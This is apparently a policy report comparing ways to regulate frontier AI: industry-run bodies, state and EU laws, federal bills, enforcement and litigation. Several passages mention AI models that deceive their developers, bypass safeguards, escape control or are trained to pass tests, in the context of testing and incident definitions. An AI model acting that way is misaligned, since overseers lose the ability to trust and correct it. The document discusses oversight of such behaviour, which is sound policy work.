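Hassabis's proposal is closer to the Takeover Panel's method because his body would examine a model while the developer could still change it. The body would test for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to bypass its safeguards. It would update the tests perhaps every quarter, and eventually write its own tests, unseen by developers, so that they could not train their models to pass. It could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger were serious enough, a power that none of the other plans includes.

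The tests may not support confident rulings, though. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, point out that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Models become too capable for the benchmarks to measure, evaluators do not report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate is weak evidence about a system that changes after the test. Evaluators also need access, which each company now grants at its own discretion, one release at a time. A body with early access to every company's models would also be an obvious target for foreign spies.

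In April, Thomas wanted the Frontier Model Forum to become the regulator, with a board seat for each member. By July, he had decided that members should elect a smaller number of industry representatives, since one seat each would make the board too large and let every company push for rules that suited it. He also dropped the idea of a new agency as supervisor because it might take years to set up.

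The status of the Bessent plan is unclear. In July, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it and President Trump had not yet seen it. In September, Bessent told a House committee that the administration had spent six months on an AI framework, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. He also warned against "regulatory capture" by the large developers and opposed any liability exemption for them, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. Bessent was then a candidate to become Trump's main adviser on AI, according to The Standard's *US Treasury secretary could take on AI czar role, source says*, but Trump chose Clayton to lead the task force instead.

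No decision on Bessent's plan had become public by early December. If the administration revives the plan, it will probably do so through the task force's recommendations. Hassabis had wanted the body he proposed to be running before the end of 2026.

### Who would enforce the rules

In his July article, Thomas calls enforcement the "least developed" part of the proposals. They mostly agree that a body should set standards for models to meet before release, but they don't agree on who checks compliance or what happens if a developer disputes or ignores a finding.

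Under his proposal, enforcement staff, separate from the people who design the tests, would begin by auditing how a developer chooses its data, trains its models and monitors them after release. If they found a possible violation and the developer disagreed, the two sides would first try to agree on a fix. Formal hearings would be for the rare disputes they could not settle. The developer could then appeal to the SRO's board, the supervisor and a federal court.

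The self-regulatory organization (SRO) would handle lighter sanctions, such as further tests for a borderline model or closer monitoring of a repeat offender. The supervisor could enforce the rules directly, but Thomas expects it to concentrate on serious violations because its staff and money would be limited. It could also punish the SRO for failing to do its job.

Thomas also wants developers to appoint safety officers, who would sit together on a committee that could communicate directly with the SRO's board. The SRO could require officers who approve safety tests to hold a licence. The risk of losing it would give officers a personal reason to reject a bad test, and they could take the licence to another employer.

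Thomas thinks members would support enforcement because they want their rivals to face scrutiny. This is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee good enforcement. A developer could use complaints to delay a competitor's launch, as companies do with tactical litigation, or several developers could quietly agree to leave one another alone. The supervisor's power to act on its own initiative is a better safeguard against such agreements than against tactical complaints.

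The design also lacks time limits for appeals, of which there can be up to three after the first decision. Thomas does not say whether a model stays on the market while they are heard. The Takeover Panel can allow appeals partly because they take days or weeks and the bid timetable normally keeps running. Without similar limits, an AI developer that was losing could drag out a case until its model was obsolete.

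Most of this would need an Act of Congress, but Thomas suggests that the president could start without one by using the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement between developers, which would protect them from antitrust law. The developers would write testing guidelines for CAISI to approve, and federal agencies could then refuse to buy from any developer that did not follow them. The threat of losing government customers would work a little like cold-shouldering in London, though it would have little effect on a company that sells mainly to consumers and much more on one that wants defence contracts.

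### Competing private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes instead that several private regulators compete. The government would decide what results it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private companies that can achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators and follow its rules. The regulators would compete on price and on how well their methods work, and the government could revoke the licence of any that failed to achieve the required results.

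Competing regulators could produce better tests than a single one, but developers might choose the most lenient. Bond-rating agencies face a similar conflict because bond issuers pay for their ratings, and Nguyen and colleagues note that this arrangement damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Under Hadfield and Clark's scheme, the government is supposed to withdraw the licences of lax regulators, but it would have to notice that their standards had slipped before a disaster made it obvious.

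Thomas objects to one version, in which a government-backed group of experts sets the standards and licenses auditors, whose approval a developer needs before release. He argues that the group could check the auditors' results only by developing and running its own tests, which would duplicate their work. He would have a single self-regulatory organization do the audits itself, or have auditors check the developer's process, which is easier to verify.

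Under a related scheme, private regulation is voluntary, and developers who join get protection from some lawsuits. If one member has a serious safety failure, the government can withdraw certification from the whole body, which gives members a reason to monitor each other. Thomas replies that this pressure would be weak in a body with only a few members. The small number of frontier developers is a problem for any market in regulation, since a regulator with two or three large clients could hardly risk losing one. A single compulsory body has a clear advantage in this respect.

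### Would developers control their regulator?

Critics fear that an industry-run body would serve the companies it regulates, a problem economists call regulatory capture. The body would depend on the industry for money, knowledge and staff. FINRA spreads this dependence over thousands of firms, whereas an AI regulator would have perhaps a dozen members, all rich and politically influential.

There is good evidence that firms can gain undue influence over an industry-run regulator. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), owned the Nasdaq stock market and also regulated its dealers. In 1994, a scandal broke over dealers who avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at investors' expense. The SEC found in 1996 that dealers had undue influence over NASD, which had not properly enforced some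 of its rules or investigated breaches of them. The SEC ordered 14 reforms, including more people from outside the industry in NASD's governance.

FINRA's more recent record is harder to judge. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports several complaints. Senator Elizabeth Warren has often accused it of favouring brokers over investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, thinks that fines are too low and that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities disputes, studied FINRA's new power to label high-risk brokers "restricted". FINRA applied the label to no firms in the first year, although SLCG identified at least 13 that it thought deserved it.

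SLCG worked only from public information, and FINRA may have had reasons to start slowly, so this does not prove leniency. Brokers also complain that FINRA is too harsh. According to Katten's *Financial Markets And Funds Quick Take* (2026), a review completed by two outside experts in June 2026 made 24 recommendations, some meant to make enforcement fairer to firms, including a time limit on bringing cases and a way to challenge demands for information. A regulator that always favored the industry would probably not attract such complaints, but one that was lenient with large firms and strict with small ones might.

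The chemical industry offers an example of self-regulation without sanctions. After the Bhopal gas disaster of 1984, the main American trade association required its members to adopt a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. Andrew King and Michael Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared the toxic emissions of members and other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996, allowing for the size and type of their plants. Members had higher emissions than average to begin with, and King and Lenox found no evidence that the programme made them improve faster; if anything, they improved more slowly than non-members.

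Companies chose whether to join the association, so some other difference between members and non-members could explain part of this result. It is still fairly strong evidence against relying on membership alone, and it counts more against the early, voluntary stages of the Google and Hassabis plans than against Thomas's SRO, which would have sanctions and a supervisor. According to Kahn, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, accepted the practical case for making Hassabis's scheme voluntary at first but called for a precise plan to make it compulsory, with independent audits.

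Thomas has several replies to the charge of capture. Developers already lobby in private, and an SRO would move some of that influence into a formal process with public comment. A supervisor can also watch a dozen companies more closely than 3,000. He doesn't think established developers could use costly rules to keep out newcomers, since training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars. These points are reasonable, but developers could still lobby the supervisor and Congress in private even with an SRO.

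Capture can also affect which problems a regulator deals with. Google would limit FARO to the most advanced models and to dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and leave most other harms to existing law. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google is helping to define what counts as a problem. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory organizations but argues that they cannot replace public oversight.

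### Remedies for capture

The first proposed remedy is a board with more independent members than industry members. FINRA's board has 12 seats for public members, ten for the industry and one for its chief executive. But on 2 November 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to let it reverse this majority. According to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), industry members would outnumber public members by one or two, though the audit committee would keep its public majority. FINRA argues that the old conflict of interest ended when NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006. The sale removed that conflict, but FINRA still disciplines the firms that would hold most of the seats. Congress could make such a change harder for an AI regulator by writing the independent majority into the statute.

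An independent majority also works only if its members are independent in practice. Nguyen and colleagues warn that public members' own interests can shift over time and draw a board away from the public's priorities. Thomas would require each new independent member to win the support of most industry members and most sitting independents. He wants people whom the industry respects, but this rule would let developers block anyone they expected to be tough on them. It would be safer to let the industry comment on candidates without giving it a veto.

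Thomas's second remedy is a levy on companies that supply computing power, who would pass the cost on to their customers. No single developer could then threaten the SRO's budget, and users of foreign models on American computers would contribute too. But some of the largest suppliers are also developers, and a levy on sales would miss the computing power they use internally unless the law counted it. The SRO's main protection is that nobody can refuse to pay. Thomas also proposes that the statute set upper and lower limits on the levy, which probably matters more than who pays it.

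Nguyen and colleagues would go further and keep industry money away from the people who define "safe." Developers could pay for shared testing equipment, while neutral funders paid for the standards. This directly addresses the most sensitive conflict of interest, but someone would have to find neutral funders, and Thomas distrusts annual funding from Congress because it is unstable.

The third remedy is a supervisor that can write rules itself, since an SRO run partly by developers might write only the minimum that the law requires. Thomas would let the supervisor request a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and impose its own if the SRO's answer was inadequate. This combines the federal energy regulator's existing power to order the electricity grid's standards body to propose a rule with the SEC's existing power to rewrite the rules of the bodies it supervises. Such supervision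 also helps to meet the constitutional objection to private regulators.

The threat works only if the supervisor could write a competent rule. The SEC has long supervised SROs but, as Thomas notes, lacks the expertise to judge whether a model poses a cyber or biological threat. CAISI has more of that expertise, but its director resigned in July 2026 after about three months, and Kahn reports a belief that it had lost influence in disputes within the administration. A president could also use a strong supervisor to pressure the SRO for political reasons. Thomas would therefore limit the subjects on which the supervisor could make rules, require it to give reasons and allow developers to challenge it in court.

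The supervisor's power seems the most important of the three remedies, because it can correct failures by the board or the staff. But it also makes the scheme less like self-regulation, and much of its success would depend on a capable public agency. Thomas argues that Congress could give such an agency the same flexible hiring and funding as SROs, but in practice has given them only to SROs.

### Developers outside the membership

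Membership alone does not cover every frontier model. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which rivals more expensive American systems. Hassabis would apply his tests to frontier models from any country, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Thomas agrees that the rules should cover foreign models but would not let their developers vote on them or sit on the board. Foreign nationals cannot get the security clearances needed for some tests, and he thinks Congress would never let a Chinese company help write American safety rules.

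For foreign models that stay on their developer's servers, Thomas proposes regulating the companies that offer access to them in the United States. Cloud providers and resellers could not supply a model until the SRO had certified the American version. This would restrict businesses more effectively than individuals, who can get around blocks on foreign websites.

Open-weight models are harder to regulate because their developers may have no reason to cooperate. Thomas proposes that the supervisor test these models at public expense and keep a register of those that pass. American companies could use only registered open-weight models, and would have to declare that they had not weakened the safeguards or made the model more dangerous. If a model failed, anyone who wanted to use it could propose fixes and pay for another test. These rules could keep a dangerous model out of most American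 businesses, but the supervisor could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

They also conflict somewhat with the administration's aims, since Bessent wants more American open-source models, partly to compete with China. A strict register might discourage these models, while a lenient one would let developers avoid the SRO's tests.

Google hopes that countries will eventually test their own developers' models and accept each other's results. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that American allies would readily accept the judgment of a body funded by American companies. Even a successful agreement would cover only models intended for sale abroad. As Kahn points out, a government that builds a powerful model for its own armed forces does not need access to the American market.

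## Statutes that bind frontier developers

Nobody has yet set up an industry-run regulator for frontier AI, but several legislatures have passed laws. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Enacts SB 53*, 2025), and the EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. These laws mostly require developers to write down and publish how they manage risk, and to report serious incidents. None of them requires developers to get official approval before releasing a model.

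### Who the laws cover and what they require

New York and Illinois took most of their definitions from California, so the three state laws have nearly the same core. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, was more than $500 million in the previous year.

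The state laws deal with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

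The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European Commission can add other models. The Act has no revenue test, so a fairly small company can have the heavier duties in Europe and none in California.

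| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | As in California, but report incidents within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement and share the regulator's costs | As in California, but report incidents within 72 hours; hire an independent auditor every year | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
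| Is breaking one's own framework a violation? | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | Not in itself, but it may be evidence of one |
| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
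| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties on 1 January 2028 | Duties on 2 August 2025; fines on 2 August 2026 |

Under the state laws, a large developer must publish a report on each new model that summarizes its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer can publish this report on the day it releases the model, so officials may not read about the risks until customers already have access. The Takeover Panel, by contrast, expects a company with doubts about a plan to consult it before acting.

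The laws do give officials some earlier information. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, and SB 53 gives the office that receives them no power to order changes.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers deaths or injuries that result from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. The July break-in at Hugging Face is not known to have injured anyone, so a similar incident would probably count only if the agents had also deceived their developer in this way. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death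 or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

### Turning a company's own framework into a legal duty

Large developers in California must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the developer's capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, and how it decides whether to release a model. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined even if nobody is hurt, which is a change from the voluntary commitments of 2023.

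SB 53 lists the subjects a developer's framework must cover, but the developer still decides what the framework says about them. The law does not set a maximum acceptable level of risk or require any particular safeguard, so a company with a vague framework has few commitments it could violate. A company that makes precise promises takes on more legal risk than a rival that makes vague ones, so the law discourages the precision it should encourage.

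Developers can also weaken their frameworks, though they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, and it does not forbid such changes. A developer might also keep its most ambitious promises in a separate document and argue that they fall outside the framework the law covers. The rule against false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk limits this somewhat, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

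New York's law could become stricter in practice. The *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will supervise them. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this office can also make rules. It might use that power to demand more specific frameworks, although a developer would probably challenge any rule that went beyond disclosure.

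A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement that names its main owners and contacts. It must renew the statement at least every two years and pay its share of the scheme's running costs, a charge similar to the compulsory levies that fund the Takeover Panel. The filing requirement is a little like a licence, although the statement contains nothing about the model's safety.

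The state penalties are small for large developers. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. Under the EU's 3% limit, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. The Attorney General might find many violations in one course of conduct, but SB 53 does not explain how to count them. Bad publicity and demands from customers or insurers may well worry a large developer more than the fine.

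### Independent audits in Illinois and California

Illinois is the first state to make developers hire an outside auditor. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to have an audit every year from 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor unredacted versions of its published documents and anything else reasonably necessary for the audit. It may, however, forbid copying or note-taking and insist that the work takes place on its premises.

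The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, but does not judge the framework itself. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Officials also receive a redacted copy, so the Attorney General may have to decide whether to investigate without seeing everything the auditor found. Even so, the rules on publication and independence make this audit considerably stronger than the one in the White House accord.

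California instead has two laws that regulate auditors but do not require any developer to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organisations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so the industry will help shape the standards. It must also develop procedures for suspending an organisation that has conflicts of interest or does poor work.

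Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that met the state's standards is relevant to the case but not conclusive. This gives developers a modest reason to pay for an audit, but not a safe harbour, because a court can still decide that they were careless.

The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out the audits that the law covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors must meet rules on independence, and the public can report misconduct to the agency, which can investigate and remove an auditor from the register.

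Critics doubt that AI auditing is ready. Citizen Portal reports that Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told a legislative committee that an earlier version of AB 1405 was "premature" because auditors had no objective standards to follow. She warned that a register without clear standards would lead to audits of uneven or doubtful quality and create distrust. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared AI audits to the audited accounts that businesses depend on. Both have a point, since financial auditing has long had accounting standards and AI does not yet have an equivalent. But the register does not open until 2029, a year after the deadline for SB 813's criteria, which leaves time to write some standards. Illinois, however, will require its audits before California's register opens.

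### The EU's Code of Practice and scientific panel

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to test it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model against theft. These duties address the risk itself, and go further than a duty to follow whatever framework the company has written. But they are so general that a company would struggle to know from the Act alone how much testing is enough.

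The Code of Practice fills in much of the detail. Independent experts drafted it in a process organised by the Commission's AI Office, with contributions from developers, academics and civil society groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter promise to write a safety framework, follow it, give it to the AI Office and normally submit a report on each model before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the code went beyond the Act.

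Signing the code is voluntary, but until the EU adopts formal technical standards, a provider can rely on the code to show that it is complying with the Act. A provider that doesn't follow the code has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. A signatory that broke its framework would not automatically violate the Act, but it would lose its easiest way of showing compliance, and the Commission could treat the breach as evidence that the company had failed to reduce a risk.

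This lets industry help write the detailed rules, as it does in London, and leaves enforcement to public officials. Only the Commission can enforce the duties for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can start before a model's release, possibly during training, because a company must notify it within two weeks of learning that the model has reached or will reach the computing threshold.

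Under Article 93, the AI Office can hold talks with a provider before ordering any measures. If the provider offers to take particular steps to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding. In the American states, a company's whole public framework becomes enforceable, but the company can later rewrite it. A commitment under Article 93 is narrower, but an official has agreed to it and the company cannot drop it on its own.

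The EU also has a scientific panel of independent experts. It differs from a self-regulatory panel because its members must be independent of AI developers and cannot issue rulings. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that the Commission has overlooked a model with systemic risk, it can send the Commission a "qualified alert". An alert can put pressure on reluctant officials, but the Commission can still decide not to investigate or act.

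### How officials have enforced the laws so far

There has been very little enforcement. The Commission gained its power to fine these developers on 2 August 2026 and made requests for information that month. It can fine a company solely for answering such a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. But a request does not mean that the Commission has found a violation, and an investigation can take a long time. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

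California's Attorney General does not appear to have sued a developer under SB 53, although critics have disputed whether OpenAI complied with it. Outsiders cannot easily tell how active the state has been, because incident reports, internal risk summaries and whistleblowers' reports are exempt from the public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services must each publish yearly reports of anonymised, combined information. These should at least show whether companies are reporting any incidents.

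Employees may be the most useful source of evidence. Without them, an enforcer may learn of hidden misconduct much too late, as the MWB case in London showed. SB 53 forbids developers to punish staff who handle critical safety risks for reporting, with reasonable cause, a serious danger or a violation, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. An employee who suffers retaliation can ask a court for a quick injunction. SB 53 itself provides no other injunction, so it offers no fast remedy against a dangerous release.

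### Two federal designs for stopping a model

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. The most prominent bill is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), which relies partly on a summary from the bill's sponsors, reports that the bill uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the state laws. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, comply with it and report incidents. The largest would also have to hire licensed verification organisations to assess them continuously.

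The bill would correct an important weakness of the state laws by having an Under Secretary of Commerce set minimum requirements for the frameworks. The Under Secretary would also license the verification organisations and could change the computing threshold as the technology develops. State attorneys general could choose to receive the incident reports.

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Secretary issue an "emergency order" to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the Secretary finds that the model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The order could therefore cover a model that customers have never used, which matters because several of the incidents in 2026 happened during training or testing.

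Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a rival draft that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. The draft builds on a policy framework that the company published in June. That framework would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research spending exceeds $1 billion. These developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would review the developers regularly and would have 72 hours to report any imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill.

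Under this draft, the Commerce Department would need an order from a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to stop a model, and no other federal agency could suspend one. The risk would have to be foreseeable and near-term, and it would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The harm at stake would have to exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

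California uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion to define the risks that developers must assess and disclose, while Anthropic's draft uses them to limit when the government may intervene. California's definition also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which do not appear in Baker Botts's account of the draft's grounds for stopping a model. Baker Botts notes that no disclosed incident has yet caused harm on this scale. The government would not have to wait for one, because the draft's test concerns future harm, but it would have to prove to a judge that such harm was likely soon. That could be difficult when experts disagree about what a model can do.

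There are good reasons to involve a judge. Anthropic has cause to want a clear legal test and a decision-maker outside the administration, because the Commerce Department made it disable Fable 5 in June. A judge would also make it harder for a president to threaten a developer for political reasons. The ban on other agencies would stop them from getting around the test.

The argument for an emergency order is that somebody has to bear the risk while the dispute continues. If the Secretary can act first, a mistaken order costs the developer money and delays a useful product. If the government needs a court order first, a dangerous model may keep running until the judge decides. American judges can issue temporary orders within a day or so in urgent cases, so the delay might be short if the department had its evidence ready, but it could be much longer if the department needed new tests.

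The emergency order is probably better suited to an imminent catastrophe, provided a court can review it quickly afterwards. Anthropic's draft protects better against a government that abuses its power, but Anthropic is also a company the law would bind. The concern about capture in the previous proposals applies here too, because a developer that helps write a statute can set the conditions for enforcement in its own favour.

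### Prospects after the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they took at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. In an exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Many voters were worried about data centres, so this does not amount to a mandate for model safety rules in particular.

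The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Trahan is already reworking it. Lau and colleagues summarise Politico's reporting that the new version would override only less strict state laws and would expand safety incident reporting. It would also add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, where AI does most of the work of building its successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

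Whether federal law should override state laws may be the hardest point to settle. Trahan's revised bill would set a federal minimum, so Illinois could keep its audits and other states could go further. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Developers would then have fewer sets of rules to follow, but a weak federal law could cancel stronger state ones.

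The Democrats cannot pass a bill by themselves because they are four votes short of the 60 that most bills need in the Senate, and well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto. Losing Obernolte's support would therefore set Trahan back. Both parties have shown some interest. The FRONTIER Act has 11 Democratic and Republican co-sponsors, and more than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with leaders from both parties. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because they would lose influence over the subject.

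There are also competing proposals, many of them stricter than the bill. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Representative Ted Lieu's proposal would require developers to be able to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophes. Other members propose letting people sue developers over hacking by AI agents. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator, will join the House in January and wants federal safety standards with fines and independent checks.

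Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposal goes furthest towards licensing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval to operate, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new authority. High-risk systems would have to pass government tests before release, and federal inspectors could order a shutdown. Jayapal has published only an outline, which does not yet define an "AI company".

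States may act sooner. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have gained full control of six more state governments. Several new attorneys general may also be keen to enforce technology laws.

### The case for statute and the case against it

Supporters argue mainly that a statute binds companies that would not volunteer. California's legislature found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks, but that some did not report consistently or in enough detail. A law sets the same minimum for all of them and makes it harder for one to gain an advantage by doing less. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed Jayapal's charters, arguing that banks, drug makers and nuclear operators have long had to meet public conditions before doing business.

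States are also acting because the federal government has not. When Newsom signed SB 53, he called it a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. In his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, argued that Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks.

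Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the laws of California, New York and Illinois are so similar that they have in effect created a national standard. A common objection to state laws is that developers will face a different one in every state, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, warn of an emerging patchwork. For frontier safety, Davis Wright Tremaine's view is more convincing at present, because a developer that met the shortest reporting deadline, filed New York's statement and passed Illinois's audit would satisfy most of the duties in all three states. The states also provide for developers to follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting if one appears. The patchwork could become a real problem if later states choose different definitions.

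Critics also say that legislators write vague rules for a technology they do not understand well. When Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025, she wrote that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed with the legislature to amend it, and the final version, signed in March 2026, follows California's law much more closely.

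The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. California legislators had also narrowed SB 53 before it passed, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and made risk assessments of internal models confidential.

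Some of these changes were reasonable, and compromise probably helped the bills pass. Illinois's law had the support of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and only five senators voted against it, according to the Daily Herald. But companies can weaken the rules that govern them without sitting on a regulator's board, though a public vote makes their influence easier to see than it would be inside a private panel.

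Statutes are also slow to change. SB 53 sets its computing threshold in the law itself, and California's Department of Technology can only recommend a new one each year, whereas the Takeover Panel can rewrite its own rules. New York's supervisory office and the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would have more freedom. Giving officials that freedom makes a statute more adaptable, but the outcome then depends on whether a government can hire people who understand frontier models and keep them when developers pay far more.

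## Lawsuits over safety commitments

A dispute over frontier AI safety can reach court in four ways. A developer can sue a regulator to overturn a decision, such as an order to suspend a model. A regulator can sue a developer for breaking a rule. One developer can sue another, perhaps to delay a competing release. People harmed by an AI system can sue its developer. Panels and statutes affect each kind of lawsuit differently.

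| Who sues whom | Self-regulatory panel | Statutory regime |
|---|---|---|
| Developer against regulator | Moves most disputes to the panel's own appeal body, though judicial review remains | Leaves them to the courts, sometimes after an appeal within the agency |
| Regulator against developer | Prevents most suits, because the panel gives its own rulings and needs a court only when a developer defies it | Relies on these suits, or on fines that a developer can challenge in court |
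| Rival against rival | Moves them to the panel if members agree to complain there first | Prevents suits under the statute if only officials can enforce it, but leaves suits under other laws alone |
| Injured person against developer | Leaves them alone, though the panel's findings may become evidence | Leaves them alone unless it creates a right to sue or a safe harbour |

### Why a panel might reduce litigation

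PeopleSoft's lawsuit accusing Oracle of deceptive business practices is an example of tactical litigation. Oracle later challenged PeopleSoft's defences in a trial that lasted several weeks, and PeopleSoft gave in only at the end of it.

The Takeover Panel removes most of the incentive to bring such suits. The winner gets a remedy while it is still useful, the loser cannot take the dispute to another forum during the bid, and neither side gains much by delaying, because the timetable usually keeps running.

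According to Armour and Skeel, competition complaints can still delay a bid, so bidders with a serious antitrust problem seek clearance before they make a firm offer. If the target then appealed the clearance to gain time, the Panel would probably treat the appeal as an attempt to frustrate the bid.

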